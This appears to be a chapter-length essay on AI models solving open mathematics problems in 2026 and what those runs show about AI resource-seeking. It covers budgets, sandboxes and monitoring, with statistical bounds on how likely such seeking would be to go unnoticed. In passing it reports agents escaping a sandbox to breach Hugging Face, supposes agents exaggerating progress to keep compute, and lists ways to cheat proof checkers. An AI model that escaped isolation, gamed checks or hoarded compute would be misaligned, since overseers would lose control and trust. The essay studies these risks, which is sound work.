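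Keeping *A* and *B* fixed is hard because other quantities attached to a number field usually grow too fast as its degree rises. Number theorists already knew of sequences of fields, called infinite class field towers, in which these quantities grow slowly enough. The proof takes points from high-dimensional lattices built from such fields and projects them onto the plane. The fields are of a special type in which an element of length 1 has length 1 in every coordinate, so the projection preserves the unit distances.

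The improvement is small. The simplest example in the paper by Alon and colleagues gives an ε of about 6 × 10^(−38). Will Sawin, a coauthor, has since shown that ε can be 0.014.

#### Who checked it, and what the model did alone

OpenAI asked outside mathematicians to check the proof before the announcement. One was Daniel Litt, who knew the number theory involved and wrote that he was soon convinced. He and eight others, including Bloom, Timothy Gowers and the combinatorialist Noga Alon, wrote up the shorter version.

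The model's own proof took 18 pages. Other groups have since formalized the argument in Lean. *Beyond the Library* (2026) describes a 14,831-line version that assumes two older theorems without proof. Epoch AI mentions another version of 1.2 million lines, which was that long mainly because it had to include a proof of a deep result missing from Lean's library.

According to Alon and colleagues, the model generated the mathematics "in one shot", and people then improved the exposition with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. OpenAI describes the model as a general-purpose reasoning model that nobody had trained specifically for mathematics or aimed at this problem. Its staff ran the model on a collection of Erdős problems that included this one. The announcement doesn't give the run's cost or length. It says OpenAI later measured how often its models solved the problem with different amounts of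 test-time compute, which its staff again chose.

Bloom thinks people had missed the construction because finding it took an unlikely combination of effort, judgment and knowledge. A good mathematician had to spend serious time trying to disprove something Erdős had always believed, expect other number fields to be worth exploring, and know enough class field theory to complete it. Melanie Matchett Wood, another of the nine, argues that experts with the right backgrounds would have found a counterexample if they had spent as long looking for one as they spent studying the model's. Nobody had any particular reason to bring those experts together. Wood adds that we can't learn from this result about the times when an AI claimed a proof and was wrong.

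To think about how extra computing helps, Gowers suggests measuring a proof's difficulty by the hints an expert would need to reconstruct it. If the hints amount to *k* bits of information and the expert then needs time *t*, the difficulty is something like 2^*k* + *t*, because someone without the hints could try all 2^*k* possibilities. He guesses that this proof needs rather few bits. One hint is "look for a counterexample", and another is "generalise Erdős's grid".

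When search accounts for most of the computing, doubling the computing reaches proofs only one bit further away on this measure. A proof ten bits further away needs about a thousand times as much computing, and a ten-bit hint from a colleague would remove the need for that increase. More computing always helps in this picture, as the thought experiment assumes, but a system trying to find the proof might do better to ask a number theorist.

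A later experiment suggests that the model didn't need the internet either. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) describes a many-agent system whose developers gave the problem to Gemini 3.1 Pro with internet access switched off. After 15 rounds of exploration, carrying partial results and failed attempts forward, the system produced a 22-page draft built on the same central idea. However, the people who ran it already knew that the conjecture was false and that the way to disprove it was through number fields, so they may have steered it unintentionally.

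The evidence on resource-seeking is thin. OpenAI hasn't said what tools its model had during the run, so outsiders can't judge whether it could have reached anything beyond its budget. It released an abridged version of the model's chain of thought. Arul Shankar, one of the nine mathematicians, says that most of the model's thoughts were attempts to build a counterexample, and that it moved quickly through many ideas before settling on the right one. Neither he nor his co-authors mention any attempt to get more time or computing power, but they were reading for the mathematics. Even if the model made no such attempt on this geometry problem, that would be weak evidence of how it behaved later on other kinds of tasks.

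### A budget of $300 per problem

In a lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians, Tao complained that such evidence had no controls: "Successes are announced and failures are not." Companies also don't usually say how much they spent or how far people guided the system. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, calls $2,000 a fantastic price for the results that OpenAI announced on 1 August, but notes that this excludes failed attempts and the cost of developing the model.

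The unreported failures also matter for judging whether models seek resources. If a company describes only its successes, outsiders hear mainly about the runs in which a model had the least reason to look for more computing power.

Epoch AI and Bloom tried to correct this with FrontierMath Erdős, released in September 2026. Bloom chose 68 conjectures, all open that August, that would each merit a paper in a high-level journal if a human solved them. A model gets one attempt to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, and the attempt ends once the model has spent $300 or worked for 72 hours.

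The model runs as an agent in a container, a sealed software environment with no network access. It can execute commands, start subagents and consult an offline collection of 476,000 mathematics papers. A tool reports how much of the model's budget remains.

Epoch tested five models. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra resolved two conjectures, and the other four models (GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5) resolved none. Astra disproved Problem 74, on colouring infinite graphs, for $218 in 15 hours. It proved Problem 126, on the prime factors of sums, for $247 in 16 hours.

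Epoch's staff then gave Astra further attempts, with larger budgets and some changes to the set-up. Across all attempts it resolved five of the 68, and the total cost came to over $220,000. Adamczewski and Bloom list every success:

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success | Working time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 | 27 and 84 hours |
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 | 5 to 19 hours |
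| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 | 8 to 17 hours |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 | 20 hours |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 | 41 hours |

More computing produced more solutions, but at a much higher cost per problem. The benchmark run solved two problems for roughly $20,000, or $10,000 each. Solving three others cost about an additional $200,000, or some $67,000 each. One of those three was Problem 1, from 1931, which Erdős described as perhaps his first serious problem. Astra tried most of the remaining conjectures without success, making 172 attempts on 56 of them, between two and five on each.

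#### A mistake in Astra's favour

Part of the extra spending was accidental. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so Epoch calculated its usage at GPT-5.6 Sol's rates, which turned out to be about half of Astra's. Attempts that stopped at a recorded $300 had actually spent between $545 and $572. When an attempt had actually spent $300, the budget tool still showed about $140 available.

If 65 failed attempts each cost that much, the benchmark run cost over $36,000 at Astra's actual prices. Epoch later corrected the scores by counting only solutions that had cost $300 or less. This removed one result, the $405 disproof of Problem 1, which Astra had found in the benchmark run with a larger budget than intended.

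Astra spent what the meter allowed, and Epoch had made the mistake in the meter, so the extra spending wasn't resource-seeking. The mistake also provided an accidental measure of the benefit condition. Nearly doubling the budget raised the number of solutions from two to three, so it helped in one of the 66 attempts that would otherwise have failed.

Repeated attempts also helped. Astra's only proof of Problem 548 cost $363, less than it had spent when it failed on the problem in the benchmark run, so it needed another attempt rather than a longer one. By contrast, Problem 571 cost $617 to solve, more than the benchmark run allowed for any attempt.

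Astra could divide its budget freely within an attempt, including among subagents. Epoch's staff decided which problems to attempt again and how much to spend on each new attempt.

Other people have since used computers to resolve many more of the conjectures. Epoch AI's results page, *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), lists 17 of the benchmark's 68 conjectures as solved by 29 October. OpenAI published proofs of many of these in a single release that month.

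### No reported events in 68 runs

Nobody has reported that Astra tried to exceed its budget in any of the 68 benchmark attempts. Zero events in 68 trials give a 95% upper bound of 1 − 0.05^(1/68), or about 4.3%, on the rate per attempt. A model that tried to get more computing in one run out of 25 could therefore have produced this record. The bound assumes that the runs were independent and that somebody was looking for such attempts.

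The runs were not fully independent. The 68 conjectures come from only 65 problems, because one problem supplies three of them and another supplies two. Seven more concern Sidon sets (sets of numbers whose pairwise sums are all different), and Bloom says a single insight might settle all seven. Treating each of these groups as one trial leaves 59 trials and raises the bound only slightly, to 5.1%.

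A bigger problem is that every attempt used the same model, kind of container, instructions and budget tool. If Astra's conduct depends mainly on those things and hardly at all on the conjecture, the 68 attempts are close to a single trial. The exact formula then gives an upper bound of 95%, which rules out almost nothing. Including the other four models would give 340 attempts and an upper bound of 0.9%, but this assumes that all five models had the same rate, which nobody has shown.

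Epoch guarded carefully against cheating on the proofs. A model might tamper with Lean, prove a different statement that resembles the conjecture, or add the conclusion as an assumption. These tricks fail because the checking program compiles each submission in a separate container and rebuilds the proof from scratch. But Adamczewski and Bloom don't report that anyone searched the records for attempts to reach the network, alter the budget meter or keep a process running after the limit. The defences work whether or not anyone notices an attack, so a model could have tried all of these without affecting the published scores.

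Without a systematic search of the records, the 4.4% bound covers only the attempts to seek resources that someone happened to notice. If nobody read the records looking for such attempts, there is no useful bound.

Such a search would be worthwhile because these runs gave a model unusually good reasons to seek more resources. Astra used up its budget on 65 of 68 conjectures and had a tool that showed how much money was left, whereas few attempts in the AI Security Institute's FrontierMath tests ran out of tokens. Astra worked in a container with no network, so it had almost no opportunity to take resources, but the record of its commands would still show a failed attempt.

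Epoch's results page links to records of successful attempts where Epoch has published them. These are the least useful records for judging whether Astra seeks resources, since it solved Problem 74 for as little as $47 and needed nothing more. Records of the 65 attempts that spent the whole budget without producing a proof would be much better evidence of what Astra does when it runs short.

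## The Navier–Stokes proof and OpenAI's other results of autumn 2026

In Epoch AI's September 2026 tests, GPT-6 Astra had a nominal budget of $300 for each Erdős conjecture. OpenAI spent far more that month on the Navier–Stokes problem. According to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", with roughly 10,000 agents at work. No developer has disclosed a larger effort on a single theorem.

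### How a fluid can break down

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to a moving fluid. For a fluid of constant density with velocity *u*, pressure *p* and viscosity ν, under an outside force *f*, they are

∂*u*/∂*t* + (*u* · ∇)*u* = −∇*p* + ν∇²*u* + *f*, with ∇ · *u* = 0.

The left side is the acceleration of a small parcel of fluid. The right side adds the effects of pressure, viscosity (which tends to even out differences in speed) and the outside force. The condition ∇ · *u* = 0 means the fluid is incompressible.

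In 1934 Jean Leray proved that solutions exist in a generalized sense, but nobody knew whether a flow that starts smooth always stays smooth. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this question one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million. Proving any one of four statements wins the prize. In statements A and B, a fluid with no outside force always stays smooth. In C and D, which allow a smooth outside force, a fluid can break down.

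On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof of statements C and D. The fluid starts at rest and a smooth force sets it moving. Within a finite time, the speed at some point in the fluid grows without bound, although the total energy stays finite. Mathematicians call this a singularity, and here it is a vortex that spirals inward and stretches out like spaghetti. The proof does not settle A or B, because they concern fluids with no force acting on them.

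The proof needs a velocity that grows without bound under a smooth force *f*. If one chose any velocity that grows without bound and solved the equation for *f*, then *f* would normally grow without bound too. To keep *f* smooth, the terms for acceleration, pressure and viscosity must become enormous but cancel so precisely that the remainder is smooth. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed this approach before any AI used it.

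### How OpenAI ran the search

According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the company had been training a new internal model, "significantly more capable" than Astra, since 28 August. On 1 September its researchers heard a rumour that somebody had solved two Millennium problems, and they set the new model to work on all the open ones and a few other problems.

The model ran as many agents at once, in groups. The agents could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and send messages within their own group. Staff gave different groups different versions of the Navier–Stokes problem and also set some easier problems, including one about the Euler equations, which are the Navier–Stokes equations without viscosity. In about 50 hours, nearly 100 agents showed that solutions to the Euler equations can break down even with no outside force on the fluid.

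This result convinced the staff that Navier–Stokes was the most promising target. They moved agents from the other Millennium problems to it and gave them the Euler solution. When a further-trained version of the model became available, they switched the agents to it. They also used Codex to collect the most useful ideas from each group and turn them into new prompts. The group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents and received this kind of guidance. It finished on 5 September, about 88 hours after the first agents started. Astra then took 17 hours to write and verify the proof in Lean.

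If 10,000 agents had worked for all 88 hours, they would have done 880,000 hours of work, or about 100 years. The true figure may be lower, since staff moved some agents to the problem partway through. By OpenAI's count, the Navier–Stokes work used about 130 billion output tokens, or 41 tokens per second for each agent over 880,000 hours. That is a plausible speed for a large model writing without a break, so 100 years is the right order of magnitude.

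Work on all the problems used about 300 billion output tokens. The blogger Simon Willison calculates that the tokens would cost $15 million at Astra's public prices. At the same rate, Navier–Stokes alone would cost $6.5 million. OpenAI has not published what the internal model costs to run. The ten results OpenAI announced in August used about $2,000 worth of tokens in total at an earlier model's prices.

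OpenAI's staff decided on every budget increase that the company describes. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) likewise describes the agents as autonomous but directed by OpenAI's mathematicians. The agents therefore used a very large budget that was allotted to them, and nobody has reported that they tried to exceed it.

### The Lean proof and the written proof

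The Lean file is strong evidence that the theorem is true, but much weaker evidence that the accompanying paper is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) compared the two in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* and found that the Lean proof does not follow the written argument.

The mismatch is possible because an AI can produce a valid Lean proof of a theorem without following the argument it is translating. Bastounis and his colleagues show this with the claim that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* ≥ −1. They gave Astra a faulty proof that factored the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)². Astra used the correct factorization, (*x* + 1)(*x* − 1)², in its Lean version, and Lean accepted the file although the original proof was wrong.

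One difference between the Navier–Stokes paper and its Lean version is in a lemma about an auxiliary equation. To control the first *m* derivatives of the solution, the paper uses *m* + 4 derivatives of the input, while the Lean version uses *m* + 5. Solving the equation can magnify the part of the input with frequency *k* by a factor of about 1 + |*k*|. With the paper's four extra derivatives, the remaining terms have size (1 + |*k*|)^(−3), and their sum over a two-dimensional grid of frequencies is finite. The Lean proof uses a fifth extra derivative, so it sums smaller terms. A bound involving the fluid's pressure also has a different form and proof in Lean.

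Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the written proof is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution to the problem. OpenAI replied that its models may have found two distinct proofs. If so, people still have to check the written one in the usual way.

### The dispute over credit

The night before OpenAI's announcement, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University posted a related result. He and Levent Alpöge, who later proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude, had shown that the Euler equations can break down under a smooth force. Buckmaster alleged in a statement that OpenAI had heard of their progress and then adopted the same method for the full problem (Howlett, 2026, *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*).

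OpenAI's Sebastien Bubeck denied that the pair's work had influenced the company and said its model had solved the Euler problem by totally different means. But Howlett notes that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof follows a method similar to the pair's.

OpenAI accepts that the rumour that prompted its effort was about Alpöge and Buckmaster, and recognises their priority on the Euler equations with a force. It says neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before it was published. But both men had used OpenAI's products, and the company "cannot rule out" that de-identified data from their use helped improve its models.

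Unpublished ideas can be a more valuable resource than processors. By Gowers's measure of difficulty, a ten-bit hint helps about as much as a thousandfold increase in computing. If the pair's ideas did reach the model through training data, the company would have supplied them through its data policy, without the model seeking resources.

### Several hundred manuscripts

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts in 372 families of related results, which it said came from an internal frontier model. The next day it withdrew three because a sign error had invalidated a central argument, and revised 14 others, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) leaves out the three withdrawn manuscripts. About 42% of the main results had a Lean proof. Kevin Buzzard looked at 30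 manuscripts in his field, number theory, and thought seven were relevant. Only one of those seven had a Lean proof.

These results took much less computing than the Navier–Stokes proof. The average one used the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, which OpenAI sells to the public. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*, citing Scientific American, reports that nearly all of them came from a single agent answering a single prompt. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* quotes Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, urging people to treat that claim as "unverified" until others can use the model and replicate the results.

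OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems. If each family answers one of them, the release covers about 9% and leaves out some 3,600. Sutherland wants the company to publish the problems the model failed to solve, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). He was arguing for open science, but records of the failures would also be the best evidence on resource-seeking. The same is true of Astra's attempts on the Erdős conjectures.

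### The results of 26 October

Three weeks later, OpenAI announced results in mathematics, computer science and physics. The mathematical result is a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, which Christopher Sogge proposed in 1991. It concerns how waves smooth out when averaged over time. OpenAI says its proof works in every dimension and also settles the Kakeya conjecture. Under that conjecture, a set containing needles pointing in every direction must have the full dimension of the space around it, even if its volume is zero. Mathematicians had proved it only in up to three dimensions.

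The result in computer science contradicts the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis concerns the problem of deciding whether any assignment of true or false to *n* variables makes a logical formula true, when each clause of the formula contains three variables. Some methods are faster than trying all 2^*n* assignments, but the hypothesis says that every method needs at least 2^(δ*n*) steps in the worst case, for some fixed δ > 0. Hundreds of papers rely on it. According to Infobae's *OpenAI asegura que un modelo sin publicar refutó una hipótesis matemática* (2026), OpenAI's model found a faster algorithm on 16 October and had a Lean proof a day later. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, who helped propose the hypothesis, agreed to examine the result along with Ryan Williams of MIT.

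The physics result concerns Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces. Solving the Millennium problem about it requires a proof that the theory exists in a rigorous mathematical sense and has a mass gap, meaning that it predicts no massless particles. OpenAI claimed to have proved only existence. It gave the 1,147-page proof to a committee of five physicists under David Gross and did not publish it.

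On 10 November the committee said it was satisfied. Its members had checked that the statement proved in about a million lines of Lean matched the problem, as Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* explains. They said they "do not claim to fully understand" the written proof.

Peter Woit, a mathematical physicist at Columbia University, disputes that this solves half of the Millennium problem. In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* he quotes the official description, which excludes existence proofs based on compactness alone. Such a proof shows that a sequence of approximations has a limit but may establish little else about it. The description requires proof of further properties of the limit, which Woit says OpenAI did not provide. If he has described the proof correctly, the official text supports him, and the committee's check of the Lean code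 does not resolve his objection. The committee released the 1,147 pages later in November, after what it called "a good deal of controversy".

### A company in the machine's place

People at OpenAI wanted a Navier–Stokes proof, judged from the Euler result that more agents might find one, and moved agents to the problem. On one reading, companies now acquire the resources that the machine acquires for itself in the Riemann hypothesis catastrophe thought experiment.

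Woit makes a related charge in *Slopocalypse*, where he writes of an "OpenAI alignment problem". He argues that mathematicians earn credit for solving problems, although solutions are only a proxy for understanding, and that OpenAI tried to collect as much of that credit as it could by running its model on 4,000 problems. The Association for Human Mathematics called the October release a demonstration of power and asked mathematicians to stop working with the company.

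The reading is right about who decided how much computing to use. But a company, unlike the machine in the story, has other uses for its money, so its penalty λ on further computing in the earlier formula is well above zero. OpenAI spent millions of dollars on Navier–Stokes and stopped once it had a proof that Lean accepted. It published two days later, and other people discovered that the paper and the Lean code disagreed. Bostrom's paperclip maker would have kept checking instead of publishing then, because it always has another reason to check its work.

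The story also differs from OpenAI's case in making the theorem the machine's final goal and computing only a means to it. OpenAI says that it was evaluating its model and wanted to inform the world about the pace of AI progress, and that it does not intend to claim the prize. Woit suspects that the later physics announcement was meant to help the company sell shares. On either account, the theorem was a means to something else. OpenAI already had the computing power for its business and used some of it on Navier–Stokes for less than a week.

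Companies sought resources long before they had AI, and competitors, courts and governments can restrain them. The machine in the story is dangerous because nobody can restrain it. OpenAI's conduct is therefore not evidence for or against claim B, that an unbounded maximiser with the means would seek resources.

However, the way OpenAI allocated computing power affects how much we can infer from the absence of resource-seeking. If a developer provides more computing power whenever a system makes progress, the system has less to gain by taking it. After the agents succeeded with the Euler equations, staff responded by putting more agents on Navier–Stokes. A system that cared only about computing power might also have solved the Euler problem, because good work was a reliable way to get more. There is no evidence that the agents had this motive, but their success doesn't rule it out.

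The groups working on other Millennium problems are a better test, because staff took agents away from them. A group inclined to protect its computing resources would have had a reason to resist, perhaps by exaggerating its progress. OpenAI has not said whether these groups were warned or how they responded.

### What OpenAI has not disclosed

OpenAI says it applied the same strict safeguards as in all its evaluations of frontier models, "including monitoring and isolation". It does not explain what it monitored, what would have raised an alarm or whether anything did. It also does not say whether agents could start more agents, or whether the machines that ran their code had any connection to the outside.

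In July, OpenAI agents in a different evaluation broke out of their sandbox and breached the AI company Hugging Face, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026). Because isolation can fail in this way, the Navier–Stokes agents may have had some opportunity to take resources, even if OpenAI intended to give them none.

People could not have read everything the agents wrote. Reading the 2.7 million messages about Navier–Stokes at ten seconds each would take 7,500 hours. The 130 billion tokens would take one person about 3,000 working years to read. OpenAI must have relied mostly on automated monitoring, and outsiders can't tell how often its monitors would miss an agent looking for a way to escape.

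Suppose, as a guess, that the probability is 0.3 for opportunity, 0.7 for benefit, 0.8 for ability, and 0.4 for OpenAI both noticing an acquisition and making it public. Then *q*, the chance that the public would have learned of an acquisition by a system disposed to take resources, is about 0.07. The absence of any report then lowers the probability of that disposition from 50% to 48%. The 10,000 agents do not count as 10,000 independent trials, because they shared a model, safeguards and a message channel.

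Now suppose independent reviewers searched the full records, had a 90% chance of recognising any attempt, and found none. If a system with this disposition would try whenever it stood to benefit, even where the safeguards blocked it, *q* would be 0.7 × 0.9, or 0.63, and the probability would fall from 50% to about 27%.

OpenAI has made no such review public. The independent mathematicians who advise it have urged AI companies to disclose the model, prompts and computing behind each result, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*. OpenAI released neither the prompts nor the computing time for each problem in the October manuscripts. Even with all these details, outsiders could not tell whether an agent had tried to open a network connection or keep a process running. They would need the agents' command logs and the alarms that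 OpenAI's monitors raised.

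## The Riemann hypothesis, attempted and then proved with Claude

In the summer of 2026, before OpenAI set its agents to work on the Navier–Stokes problem, Jarred Sumner, an Anthropic staff member who is not a mathematician, gave Claude the task from the thought experiment. He told an unreleased version of the model to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis and left the mathematics to it. Claude proved a strong result about the zeros that the hypothesis concerns, but not the hypothesis itself. Alpöge announced a full proof of the hypothesis in November, after about six weeks of work with Claude.

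Almost everything outsiders know about Claude's conduct in the two projects comes from Anthropic or its employee Alpöge. Nobody independent of the company has reported searching either project's logs for resource-seeking.

### The August attempt

Claude worked in Claude Code, a program that lets the model run commands on a computer. According to *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (Anthropic, 2026), Claude generated and tried 650 ideas, none of which worked. Sumner told it to try again. Claude then spent a day and a half directing about 60 subagents, which ran 2,400 shell commands and wrote hundreds of Python scripts. It produced 31 million output tokens over the two sessions.

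Two of the subagents developed the main ideas, and 13 others contributed ideas to those two. Another 30 looked for new ideas and found none. Thirteen checked the arguments, and the last two helped write the paper.

Mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6% of the zeros that matter for the primes lie on the critical line, where the real part is 1/2. Claude raised the figure to 67.2% by combining recent work by Baluyot, Goldston, Suriajaya and Turnage-Butterbaugh with a paper Enrico Bombieri published in 2000.

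The proof uses a quadratic form, an expression such as *x*² + 2*xy* − 3*y*² in which every term has degree two. Zeros on the line give directions in which the form is positive, and zeros off the line give negative ones. Claude then used an inequality that limits the number of such directions. A simple inequality of this type uses the form's eigenvalues, which measure its size in each independent direction. If the eigenvalues add up to a positive number *S* and their squares add up to *Q*, at least *S*²/*Q* of them are positive. For example, if 100 eigenvalues have *S* = 80 and *Q* = 100, at least 64 are positive. Number theorists can estimate sums like these from the primes without knowing where the zeros are.

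Even a share of 100% would not prove the hypothesis, because infinitely many exceptions can make up a share of zero, as the square numbers do among all whole numbers. James Maynard, a number theorist at Oxford, said that the result contained a real new idea, but that there was "no pathway" from such approaches to the hypothesis (quoted in Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem*). Anthropic did not expect the techniques to lead to a proof either.

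After reaching the result, Claude had subagents look for counterexamples and prove the result again from scratch. It also downloaded 54 papers to check whether anyone had already published it. It offered to write a paper and recommended that a human number theorist check the work. Alpöge and his colleague Ralph Furman did so, and two outside experts, Brian Conrey and Dan Goldston, examined the paper at short notice. Claude and another member of staff then wrote a version of the proof that Lean accepted. Three days after the announcement, Anthropic corrected its post to credit Aryan, another mathematician, with starting the line of research the result depends on.

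### A system that needed encouragement

Claude stopped after 650 ideas, although Sumner was willing to let it continue, whereas the machine in the story never stops while more computing might help. After Claude stopped, Sumner mostly sent messages such as "keep going" and "believe in yourself". Anthropic used similar encouragement when Claude helped to disprove the Jacobian conjecture, a decades-old claim about when a polynomial map has a polynomial inverse. Alpöge announced that disproof in July, and several independent mathematicians have verified it, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*.

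Anthropic suggests that Claude learned in training that open problems are hard and that AI models are limited. That may explain a low estimate of its chances, but a maximiser would still try despite one.

This version of Claude therefore seems not to fit the first premise of the argument behind the catastrophe, that the system picks whatever makes a correct proof most probable. It also settled for a result that was not a step towards the proof. Its early stop is better evidence of this than the lack of any reported resource-seeking, because Claude could have continued just by working longer, whereas taking more computing would have required an opportunity and the ability to use it.

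However, Claude may have stopped out of habit rather than because of a goal. Developers usually train models to report back after a certain amount of work, and Claude resumed after only a few words from Sumner. A long-horizon model with more training in persistence might not have stopped. The episode also doesn't count against claim B, which concerns only unbounded maximisers.

### The four conditions in August

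Claude had a shell and an internet connection, so it had some opportunity to take resources, for example by looking for stored passwords, contacting other services or leaving a process running. Anthropic has not said what else was on the computer, which sites Claude could reach or whether a person had to approve its commands. It also mentions no limit on tokens or subagents, and Claude Code provides for subagents, so starting 60 of them was a use of the allotted budget, as was downloading public papers.

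The Navier–Stokes agents produced about 4,000 times as many tokens as Claude did in August. At the price Willison used for Astra's tokens, Claude's output would have cost only about $1,550. More computing might have pushed the share above 67.2%, but it probably would not have led to a proof. If Maynard is right, no amount of work along these lines would have proved the hypothesis. Claude could not have been sure of that beforehand, so a system disposed to take more computing might still have tried to get it.

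Observers had a fair chance of noticing any resource-seeking. One person could read all 2,400 commands in under seven hours, at ten seconds each, though reading all 31 million tokens would take about nine months. Anthropic published what it calls detailed transcripts of the process, so outsiders can check, but it does not say whether the transcripts cover all 60 subagents.

Rough guesses from the set-up are 0.8 for opportunity, 0.3 for benefit, 0.5 for ability and 0.6 for detection. Multiplied together, they give *q*, the chance of catching a system disposed to take extra resources, as about 0.07. The lack of any report therefore lowers the probability of that disposition only from 50% to 48%. An independent reader could instead search complete transcripts, with a 90% chance of recognising even a failed attempt. If a disposed system would try whenever it stood to benefit, *q* would rise to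 0.27, and finding no attempts would lower the probability to about 42%. It would fall no further mainly because Claude had so little to gain.

### Six weeks with Alpöge

In November Alpöge, a number theorist, chose the direction. He had wanted to prove the hypothesis since he was a student. After graduating from Harvard in 2014, he told a Turkish television channel that this was his dream, according to Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI*.

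He described the work in a four-page note, which Mowshowitz quotes at length in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The note's timeline starts on 6 October with the words "Stepanov determinant", which Mowshowitz takes to refer to an OpenAI announcement. OpenAI released its 722 manuscripts that day, so the work may have started from a competitor's published mathematics. Alpöge and Claude made the breakthrough on 15 November by combining several methods, according to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026). By the next day they also had a proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which makes the same claim about a family of related functions, the Dirichlet L-functions. These functions describe how primes are spread among sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15, ….

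The proof derives from an argument that Sergei Stepanov published in 1969 for a simpler setting, in which polynomials replace whole numbers. To show that a certain kind of equation cannot have too many solutions, Stepanov built a polynomial that has a repeated zero at every solution, just as (*x* − 2)¹⁰ has a zero repeated ten times, or of multiplicity 10, at *x* = 2. A polynomial of degree *D* has at most *D* zeros, counting repeats, so if it has a zero of multiplicity *m* at every solution, there can be at most *D*/*m* solutions. For example, if the polynomial has degree 1,200 and each of these zeros is repeated ten times, the equation has at most 120 solutions.

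A zero of a polynomial is repeated if the polynomial's derivative is also zero there. The main obstacle to carrying the argument over to whole numbers is that they have no useful derivative. Alpöge and Claude replaced multiplicity with a long chain of theta lifts. A theta lift turns one automorphic form, a highly symmetric function, into another with a different kind of symmetry.

The length of the chain depends on how far one counts primes. Number theorists often count them with the von Mangoldt sum, which adds log *p* for every power of a prime *p* up to a limit *X*. For *X* = 10, the powers are 2, 3, 4, 5, 7, 8 and 9, and the sum is log 2,520, or about 7.8. The sum is roughly *X*, and the Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to the claim that the error is never much larger than √*X*. Claude suggested a chain of about √*X* lifts, or about a million when *X* is a trillion.

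Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has published an analysis in which the argument has 15 steps. According to Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %*, one central idea is to construct objects that must be divisible by a very high power yet cannot be very large. These requirements conflict because a whole number divisible by 2¹⁰⁰ is either zero or at least 2¹⁰⁰. The conflict eventually gives estimates with the exponent 1/2.

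#### Who contributed what

Alpöge says he was already trying to combine two ideas from a simplified version of the problem, and that he guided the work to the right setting for them. In that setting, he writes, Claude "began to leave me in awe". He says he and Claude decided together to look at chains of theta lifts, and he credits Claude with the length of the chain. He says this was one of tens of such contributions.

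He also admits he has not mastered everything in the proof. IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) mentions higher-rank automorphic forms as an area he knows less well. In a footnote reported by Hindustan Times, he warned that his account of the parts Claude worked out came from a machine-written summary and "might make zero sense".

The mathematician Steven Strogatz compared the pair to "a very skillful jockey riding a really fast horse" (quoted in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann hypothesis been solved?*). The note supports that description, but the only first-hand account of the collaboration is Alpöge's, written within days of finishing. His account fits with what happened in August, when Claude worked with a non-mathematician and made no progress on the hypothesis itself. But Anthropic may have improved the model between that attempt and the proof with Alpöge, so we can't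 tell how much of the difference was due to him.

By Gowers's measure of difficulty, pointing Claude towards Stepanov's method could have been worth an enormous amount of computing.

### What the Lean communities certified

Alpöge published a library of 17,374,215 lines of Lean in 175,187 files, but no paper. On 21 November, the communities around Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified that "both the statement and the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis are correct", according to Mint. The organisations that develop Lean and Mathlib endorsed the certificate.

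The formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis in Mathlib comes from an earlier project, not from Alpöge or Claude. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) described that project more than a year before the proof. According to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026), two independent tools confirmed that the library proves exactly the statement in Mathlib.

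Lean checks the proof with a small program called the kernel, which tests every step against a few basic axioms. Kernels have had bugs. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written versions in several languages, because the same bug is unlikely to occur in all of them. Andrew Sutherland of MIT ran several checkers and published a log. Nanoda accepted the proof in about 28 minutes, and con-leche took just over three minutes. A third checker accepted all 175,187 files after Sutherland raised a limit on the number of steps, which five of the files had hit.

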